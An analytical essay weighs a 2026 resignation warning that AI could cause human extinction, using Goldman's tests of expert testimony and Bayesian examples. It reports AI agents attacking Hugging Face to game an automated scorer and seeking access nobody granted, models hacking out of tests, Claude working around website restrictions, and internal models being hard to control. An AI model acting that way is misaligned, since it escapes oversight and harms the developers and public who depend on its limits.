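Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to develop advanced AI first. He said that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

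Most of his three years were at OpenAI. TechSpot (2026) dates his move to Anthropic to July 2026, which would mean he spent about two months there. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) says he spent roughly four. A reporter who interviewed him said in a broadcast carried by TPT, a public television station, that Anthropic's reputation for safety had attracted him. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher, but his job was to make models more capable. He therefore saw directly how fast they were improving, but had less experience of the work meant to control them.

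Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, replied to Coxon's post about the end of the decade. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing all it could, but said it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. TechSpot reports that he also said the risk from current models is low. He was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge from recursive self-improvement.

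Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers can only "nudge" AI systems toward better behaviour.

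Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from others who joined in. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems Thorstad criticized, had left Google DeepMind in June and said Coxon was right about what many researchers believe. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

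Paul Christiano's statement was notable because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and he attributed his change of view to recent progress.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims but greater ability could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

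The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). He also accused the industry of having "lied" about AI's risks for too long, according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company first, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at a global agreement. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary.

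### Ten claims, one new fact

These posts mixed three kinds of claim: reports of what people inside the companies believe, facts the public lacked, and arguments about the future. The table sorts the ten main claims by kind and lists what might let an outsider check each one.

| Claim | Speaker | Kind | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Coxon | belief | an anonymous survey of staff |
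| Executives express more fear in private than in the press | Coxon | belief | internal messages or sworn testimony |
| The chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is above 10% | Hubinger | belief | nothing at present |
| Senior staff are more concerned | Marks | belief | a staff survey sorted by rank |
| There is a "meaningful" near-term risk of irreversible loss of control | Christiano | belief | nothing at present |
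| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | new fact | outsiders with access to its research |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Coxon | argument | tests of each new model |
| Recursive self-improvement could produce a superintelligence that nobody can align | Hubinger | argument | partly, measurements of AI's role in research |
| Competition keeps companies building despite the danger | Marks | argument | whether a company slows down alone |
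| Agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Amodei | argument | tests of hacking and alignment, then the deadline itself |

Half of the claims are about what people believe, four are arguments, and only one is a new fact. Coxon's remark about executives is almost another, but he didn't name any executives or describe any conversations.

Hubinger's admission is the most useful item on the list. Outsiders could see that no company had published a convincing plan for controlling superintelligence, but they could not rule out that one existed in private. Hubinger, who is in charge of this work at Anthropic, has now said that the company doesn't have one. Nolan describes the companies' hope that more capable models will work out how to make their successors safe, but Hubinger evidently doesn't consider this a plan. His admission shows that the problem is unsolved, but not that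 anyone will build superintelligence before solving it.

The companies' official announcements gave the public more new facts than the September posts did. As an example of misalignment, Marks cited models that had hacked their way out of tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed in July. In August, Anthropic revealed an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

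### How much should insiders' beliefs count?

After September, it is hard to deny that many people at Anthropic, including senior ones, believe AI could kill everyone. Coxon's colleagues confirmed this under their own names within hours, at some risk to their employer's reputation. But nobody surveyed the staff, and employees who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post than those who agreed.

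His claim is also weaker than it sounds, because "could" is true even of a 1% chance. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) objects to turning this kind of possibility into a deadline. He points out that predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that, by then, someone will deploy them and they will defeat the safeguards and eliminate humanity.

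Some reports made the deadline stricter by confusing two periods. Hubinger said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but paddo's summary gives his figure as more than 10% "this decade", which ends in 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the part before the end of 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Hubinger probably wouldn't spread the risk evenly across the years. He considers current models low-risk, so he may put most of it in the later years, and his estimate for 2030 may be lower than this one.

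In another way, reports made his estimate look less unusual than it is. Nolan compares it with the 10% median from AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI, which set no deadline and covered more than extinction. AI Impacts' closest question with a deadline, of 100 years, got a median of 5%. Spreading both risks evenly gives:

Hubinger: 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.0% a year

AI Impacts: 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.05% a year

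Hubinger's figure is about 20 times as high, even though it covers only extinction. Either he knows something most AI researchers don't, or he interprets the same evidence very differently. His post includes no calculation that would help a reader tell which.

Marks's remark about seniority gives only weak support to the first explanation, even though senior staff usually see more. In AI Impacts' survey, seniority made little difference to researchers' estimates. Anthropic's most senior people also include founders who left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety, so they may have been the most worried from the beginning. Stronger evidence would show that people become more worried after they gain access to better models.

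Marks's phrase "similarly bad outcomes" is also unclear. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be about as bad as extinction. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the things exposed to it, and their vulnerability, and objects that the only hazard named here is "AI". Permanent loss of control over humanity's future is a reasonable answer to his question, and Marks may have meant that. If so, Marks's statement is about existential risk, and nobody can tell how much of it is about people dying.

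Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The phrase fits one serious objection, that colleagues can frighten one another, each treating the others' fear as new evidence. Lichtenberg describes a similar process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". Coxon's first post drew 169 million views within five days, while Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million in 2024. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centers helps explain the difference. He notes that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence that Coxon is right or wrong.

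The same point limits the official's dismissal, which explains how agreement could spread without good reasons but doesn't replace examining the reasons. Christiano is the hardest of the group to dismiss in this way, because he had publicly expected things to go better. But he wrote an influential paper with Amodei in 2016 and belongs to the same circle of researchers, so his agreement isn't fully independent.

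### The demand for proof

Several journalists thought Coxon had given people nothing to act on. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon identified no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted it would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had not revealed any non-public information about the practices that worried him.

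They have a good case. Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021, gave journalists and regulators thousands of internal documents, and the company had to respond to their contents. Anthropic and OpenAI had no specific accusation to answer. A regulator who believed every word of Coxon's posts still wouldn't know which decision to investigate. The public would learn much more from one example of managers ignoring a safety team's warning than from another statement that people are afraid.

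One reply is that employees usually have a duty of confidentiality. Someone who published internal emails could be sued, and details of training methods might help other companies go faster, which is the opposite of what Coxon wanted. This explains why he shared no documents, but not why he gave no examples. He could have described, without naming a project, an occasion when a safety concern was overruled for commercial reasons. Critics can't know whether he withheld such an example or had none.

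Another reply is that Coxon wasn't accusing anyone of hidden misconduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives a careful version of his argument: the safety work is real but not enough to withstand the pressure on it, researchers continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. Anyone can assess that argument using public information about the race between the companies. Forlini grants that a warning with few details may have made it easier for other employees to speak, since they didn't feel they had to bring proof.

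The most important reply is that the danger lies in systems that don't exist yet. Zeteo reports that Coxon told CNN he was afraid of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent", not of what current models could do. Hubinger said much the same about superintelligence. Nobody can provide a screenshot of a future system killing people, and requiring one would make it impossible to warn of any unprecedented disaster in time.

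We expect an engineer who thinks a planned bridge will collapse to show the calculations, even though the collapse hasn't happened. For AI, the equivalent is a detailed argument like Carlsmith's, with steps that other people can dispute. The posts were too short for that. Working at Anthropic is also less of an advantage in judging such an argument than in describing what happens at the company. Insiders know most about their companies' current models and decisions, but they said little about either in September.

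Amodei's forecast was the main exception. It has a cause, a mechanism, a scale and a period ending in September 2027. The UK government's December tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly broke into a well-secured simulated network, make the ability he describes more plausible, but they don't show whether a group of agents would again cooperate against its developers. His forecast is also about economic damage, so if it came true, the result would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

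### Are only a few strange agents dangerous?

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the companies are behaving recklessly but thinks they are wrong about the danger. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. OpenAI checked tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

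Newport thinks the dangerous agents are a narrow type that combine hacking tools with a model that has lost its safeguards. They also have few checks on what they can do, and they run for days without supervision, prompting the model for new ideas whenever they get stuck. To him, the obvious solution is for companies to stop making these particular agents more powerful, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue.

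His description fits the Hugging Face attack well. OpenAI's later experiment also supports him, since agents were far less likely to attack when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. His description fits less well with the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, in which Claude worked around restrictions on ordinary websites. Those cases did little harm, so Newport may still be right about which agents can do serious damage today.

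The solution would also be harder than Newport suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which companies run partly to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release. Newport guesses instead that companies build these agents in the hope of creating a godlike superintelligence. Without such tests, companies would know less about the danger, but they could run them with better isolation, which would address much of his complaint. Giving up long unsupervised work would be harder, because by August AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only broad human oversight.

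Newport rejects extinction mainly because he considers language models too "jagged and limited" for agents built on them to become superintelligent. Recent results have made much of the "limited" claim outdated. On September 8, the day before Newport responded to Coxon, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In December, GPT-6.2 Astra did original security research while attacking the simulated network.

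The first word still applies, since even GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks. A system can be superhuman at mathematics and still lack other abilities it would need to take over, such as running a supply chain. So Newport may still be right that agents of this kind won't become superintelligent, but he now needs to say which missing ability would stop them. He also grants that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm", and he and Amodei agree on that.

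### The models outsiders can't test

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

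OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. In these responses, neither company denied that staff are worried.

Unlike the September posts, this report describes concern about models that already exist. Eleven weeks earlier, Hubinger had called the risk from current models low, but it is unclear whether he was including unreleased ones, or whether the models that worried people in November existed then. The two accounts may also be about different dangers. A model could be unsafe to release because criminals would use it to break into banks, even if it could not kill everyone and had no goal of doing so.

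Axios had argued in September that it would be "reckless" not to take insiders seriously, given that they see models the public can't, although it also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Insiders' access is a good reason to investigate what they say. But the November account reached the public through a news report, without the test results outside researchers would need to judge what "hard to contain" means. The phrase might refer to an agent that tried a forbidden website and gave up, or to one that stayed hidden in the company's systems for a week.

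Outsiders can test released models, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, and compare the results with what the companies said beforehand. They can also read the companies' risk reports, which is how they learned that Model 2 existed, and the prospectuses that companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Nolan notes that companies have to disclose risks in these prospectuses, perhaps including existential ones. But lawyers have a reason to list every conceivable risk, so a mention of extinction would be weak evidence that executives expect it.

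Outsiders can examine unreleased models only with the developer's permission. METR's investigators, for example, got only six days inside OpenAI. Amodei has promised outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can report incidents and examine how Anthropic trains its models. With that access, they could check Hubinger's statement that there is no plan and the November claim that models are hard to control. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could also publish findings that Anthropic disliked.

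## How can a listener judge an informal warning?

METR's investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had written, but most people who hear that AI might kill everyone can't check the claim themselves, and they hear other people with impressive careers call it nonsense. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson in this position could reasonably trust one expert over another. He listed five things to look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, assessments by people qualified to judge them (including their credentials), their interests, and their track records.

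### When is someone's word evidence?

Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have no reason to doubt the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. The speaker might be right by luck, but would have said much the same whatever drove past. Similarly, a warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to give it if the danger were small.

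Here is an example with invented numbers. A listener sees a 10% chance that the danger from AI is high. The head of an AI company then announces that it is. The listener thinks there was a 90% chance of such an announcement if the danger is high and an 80% chance if it is low, since warnings also bring publicity. The listener's confidence that the danger is high should become

(10% × 90%) ÷ (10% × 90% + 90% × 80%) ≈ 11%

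Now suppose that a researcher the listener knows resigns over the danger and gives up a fortune. Few people would do that in either case, but the listener puts the chance at 20% if the danger is high and 4% if it is low:

(10% × 20%) ÷ (10% × 20% + 90% × 4%) ≈ 36%

The resignation has a much bigger effect because it is five times as likely when the danger is high as when it is low. The executive's announcement is only 1.1 times as likely, so it should barely change the listener's estimate of the danger. Nobody can measure these ratios for real speakers, but Goldman's tests help a listener guess whether a ratio is close to 1 or well above it.

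### Does building AI make someone an expert on its dangers?

Only specialists can check most of the claims in an expert's argument. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something by watching experts answer one another. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent keeps leaving objections unanswered, she probably knows more, though a polished speaker can create the same impression.

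An informal warning contains almost no argument for opponents to answer, so a listener has to find a longer argument behind it. Carlsmith's report is a good place to look, because Soares thought it far too optimistic and Thorstad rejects arguments of its kind. All three give detailed reasons for their views.

Skeptics should have to give reasons too. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, calls predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he sees a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. That is much easier to defend than a 0% chance of it ever happening, but nobody has a tested model that gives 0%, so his own estimate is open to the same criticism of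 being unscientific.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. No one has yet shown this ability on the question of whether AI will cause extinction, so there may be no experts on it by that definition. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and arguments thoroughly, even if their conclusions are wrong. Hinton and Thorstad could both be experts in that sense.

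Forecasting extinction also requires knowledge of several fields. People who build AI are well placed to judge how fast models are improving and how training can go wrong. But whether a government would shut down a dangerous system in time is a political question, and whether an epidemic could reach isolated villages is a question of medicine and geography. AI developers' expertise therefore applies more to the early steps of Carlsmith's argument than to the later ones.

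A speaker's credentials aren't enough to judge a warning by. Goldman treats credentials as a record of other experts' approval, so it matters what those experts approved. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, not for forecasting. LeCun, unlike the other two, isn't worried about extinction, so a listener can't use the award to decide which of the three to believe.

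### Do warnings sell AI?

Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company-funded study that criticizes the drug deserves special attention because its sponsor had a reason to want a different result. An AI executive's warning that his own product could kill everyone seems to deserve attention for the same reason.

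Critics reply that the warning is good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still be advertising. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, argues that insiders who talk about extinction are saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, while distracting people from harm that AI already does.

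Some comments from Wall Street support this. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the attention was "what you want" when preparing to sell shares. If AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors feared the talk could backfire by leading the White House to take part of a company.

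Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the prospectus acknowledged concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. The warning evidently didn't frighten investors away, but it's impossible to tell whether it attracted any, because nobody knows how the shares would have sold without it.

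#### The charge about regulation

Another theory is that AI companies want strict rules because small competitors couldn't afford to follow them. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry gaining control over its own regulators. The Daily Wire applied the theory to Coxon's resignation, calling the resignation "an op". It reported that officers of three nonprofits reposted his announcement within 15 minutes, and that all three groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a leading investor in Anthropic.

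Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with anyone. Quick reposts are also to be expected from people who already campaign on the subject, whoever funds them. They show that Coxon had allies ready to spread his message, but not that Anthropic planned it.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the most thorough reply to these theories. His evidence shows that Dario Amodei didn't invent his fear of AI to sell Claude. Alexander links to a record of Amodei debating how to deal with superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei didn't work in technology. Alexander also describes Amodei worrying in 2017, while working at OpenAI, about a race in which companies neglect safety.

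Alexander also points out that many researchers with nothing to sell are worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was therefore at least 10%, up from 5% on the general question in 2023. But he goes too far in saying that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because Hubinger's estimate had a deadline and the survey question, as Alexander quotes it, has none.

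Alexander's evidence doesn't refute Serazio, because a company can profit from the fear even if the fear came first. But if the critics are entirely right, and executives would give these warnings whether or not the danger was real, the ratio would be 1. The warnings would then not be evidence that AI is dangerous, but they wouldn't be evidence that it is safe either.

#### Interests on the other side

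People who dismiss the danger can have money at stake too. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers train their models on, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal. Revell reports that Huang prefers existing laws to new AI regulation. LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang suspects the motives of those who issue warnings.

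A listener can treat his dismissal as we treated the executive's warning. If a chip seller would call the danger imaginary 95% of the time when it is low and 90% of the time when it is high, a listener who began at 10% should end at

(10% × 90%) ÷ (10% × 90% + 90% × 95%) ≈ 9.5%

### What did the warning cost?

A speaker who gives something up to issue a warning is more likely to mean it. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if his warning made AI companies look more valuable and lose money if it led to the ban he suggested. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

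Sacrifices like these are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong. There is also a statistical catch. In the invented example, the listener already knew the researcher who resigned. People usually hear about a resignation because it happened somewhere in a large industry and made the news. If each of 100 researchers had a 4% chance of quitting in protest when the danger was low, the chance that at least one would quit is

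1 − 0.96^100 ≈ 98%

At least one dramatic resignation is therefore almost certain even in a fairly safe world. A listener would learn more from knowing what share of researchers have quit over the danger and how many stayed because they disagree.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

A company can also put itself at a disadvantage by acting on what it says it believes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's disclosure on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, mainly so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says that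 no safety incident prompted the decision. He considers the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly one day for every 17 days of delay. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company can keep finding improvements for the model it trains in January.

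Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's promises, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making AI more capable. He estimates that keeping this up while AI took over the company's research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, gets most of its money from a fund that advises Tallinn, according to The Daily Wire, so it has no obvious financial reason to belittle Anthropic's efforts.

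The estimate of two to three days measures the delay's effect on safety. To judge whether Anthropic means what it says, a listener needs to know how much the company gives up by delaying. It could lose customers to a rival with a newer model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But one reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks on other work anyway. Outsiders can't currently rule that out. Another reader thought a fake delay would be a foolish risk, because an employee would probably expose it.

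Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the announcement can't have helped to sell them in the offering. This makes it better evidence of sincerity than another essay would have been, though the delay is a modest sacrifice if the danger is as great as Hubinger thinks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Readers who accept that reason can see the delay as consistent with real fear, but those who reject it will wonder why Anthropic is still competing to build advanced AI.

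### How many separate opinions are there?

Goldman shows mathematically that having many people repeat a warning doesn't necessarily make it more credible. Suppose a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing from hearing it again from a thousand followers, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Even if the followers sometimes disagree with him, their agreement adds nothing as long as they are just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right.

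The researcher who resigned raised the listener's confidence from 10% to 36%. If a colleague then repeats the warning only because he trusts her, it should stay at 36%. If he reached the same conclusion from his own experiments, and his word is worth as much as hers, the odds that the danger is high become

1/9 × 5 × 5 = 25/9, or about 74%

Most real cases lie between these two. The employees who backed Coxon in September 2026 work on similar models and read many of the same arguments, but some run their own experiments. Goldman says agreement is also some evidence when a person has looked hard for flaws in another's reasoning and would have pointed out any they found. Christiano, who had disagreed with the pessimists for years, is a better example of this than a colleague who had always shared Coxon's view.

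The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, thinks Goldman's principle isn't always true. It could fail, for example, if the followers chose their guru carefully. If a hundred good doctors all defer to the same surgeon, that is some evidence of the surgeon's skill, even if none of them has examined the patient.

In a 2024 comment that appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Hinton said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave 10 to 20% as a figure that took account of the opinions of everyone he knew.

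That is a sensible way to form an opinion, since Hinton could be wrong and his colleagues are well informed. But it creates a problem for anyone counting opinions. Suppose one expert privately believes 50% and nine believe 10%. Their average is

(50% + 9 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 14%

If all ten then defer to the average, a reporter will find ten experts who agree on 14%, although none of them reached that number independently. The agreement will look like strong evidence, and it will hide the original estimate of the one person who might have noticed something important. Listeners would learn more if experts gave both their own estimate and the one they adjusted toward other experts' views, as Hinton did on that occasion.

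Counting experts is even less useful when they disagree. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Goldman would want to know how reliable the five are and whether they reached their views independently before giving any weight to the three-to-two majority.

### Have AI's forecasters been right before?

Goldman thinks track records may be the best test, because a layperson can often check a forecast after the event. For example, in 2000 only an astronomer could predict whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

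In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and they still do. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading scans. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

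Kurzweil could extend a trend, because chess programs' ratings were rising steadily and a match has a clear winner. Hinton's forecast depended on what radiologists do besides reading scans, and on hospitals, patients and the law. A forecast of extinction is much more like Hinton's, since it depends on how institutions respond as well as on what the machines can do. But two famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember the spectacular ones. A fair record would have to include every dated forecast a person made, as the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did.

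#### A warning that physicists could calculate

Listeners can sometimes check a warning by calculation instead of relying on the speaker. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the research that became the Manhattan Project, asked whether an atomic bomb could get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the reaction spread, it would burn the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. In a 1946 report, Teller and two others compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out.

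After that, it no longer mattered whether Teller was an alarmist or what he had to gain, because anyone who knew enough physics could check the calculation. Teller had also helped to show that his worry was unfounded. But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers thought that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

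No equation shows whether a superintelligence would turn against people. The closest substitutes are measurements of individual steps, such as the UK's simulated break-ins or Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how strong the feedback in AI research must be. When a warning rests on such measurements, its credibility depends less on who gives it.

### Testing one of Hinton's warnings

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that he put the risk of extinction at 10%, after more than three years of similar warnings. When a reporter asked him in a March 2023 CBS interview for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he first joked that it was somewhere between 0% and 100% (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). He discussed the danger again in November 2026 with Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

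| Date | Outcome | Period | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | – | "not inconceivable" | *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* |
| 2023 | AI destroys humanity | – | 10–50% | Alexander |
| 2024 | existential threat | – | above 50%, or 10–20% allowing for others' views | If Anyone Builds It |
| not given | extinction | three decades | 10–20% | The Conversation |
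| September 2026 | extinction | – | 10% | Semafor |
| November 2026 | AI exterminates mankind | – | "significant" | Kennedy |

Hinton gave his reasons in an interview with *The Atlantic* two weeks after the BBC interview. Ma (2026) summarizes it in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton said that a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. This example partly supports Thorstad, who made a similar point about modern language models. Hinton still worries that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". This is the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't produce a figure of 10%.

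Hinton also cites the attack on Hugging Face, which a listener can check. According to Ma, Hinton says the agents conspired to deceive human researchers, but their main target was the automated scorer. The attack still supports Hinton's point that agents may seek access nobody gave them, but it is weaker evidence that they plot against people.

Hinton knows as much as anyone about neural networks, but no more than a well-read person about epidemics or governments. He has little apparent conflict of interest. According to Fortune (2023), he resigned from Google after more than a decade so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Leaving at 75 was probably a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a younger researcher, but he has no AI product to advertise. He is also willing to disagree with companies that share his fears. He told Kennedy it was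 good that Anthropic warned about the dangers, but he wasn't convinced by its argument for carrying on in case China gets there first.

Hinton's 10% estimate is weakest on independence. Semafor noted that he was echoing what an Anthropic scientist had said the day before, and if he was still adjusting his estimate toward other people's, it partly reflects their views. It can't count as separate evidence alongside the surveys. His record is mixed. He was right to keep working on neural networks through years when most researchers doubted them, but wrong about how soon they would outperform radiologists.

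Hinton understands the technology well and has little to gain from warning about it, so his concern gives people who dismissed extinction as science fiction good reason to reconsider. But it gives someone who already puts the risk at a few percent hardly any reason to raise that estimate to 10%. Hinton could provide a stronger reason by publishing the estimate he would give if he ignored everyone else's, with a probability for each step of the argument, as Carlsmith did.

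## Should governments act before the evidence is settled?

While a government waits to find out whether a warning about AI is true, companies can go on building more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

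### When is it worth waiting?

Here is an example with invented numbers. A government sees a 5% chance that a new kind of AI will cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. A safety rule that costs $20 billion would prevent it. The government can pass the rule now, or spend two years finding out whether the danger is real and pass the rule only if it is. If the danger is real, there is a 30% chance that the disaster happens before the two years are up. The expected losses, in billions of dollars, are:

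never act: 5% × 2,000 = 100

act now: 20

wait two years: 5% × (30% × 2,000 + 70% × 20) ≈ 31

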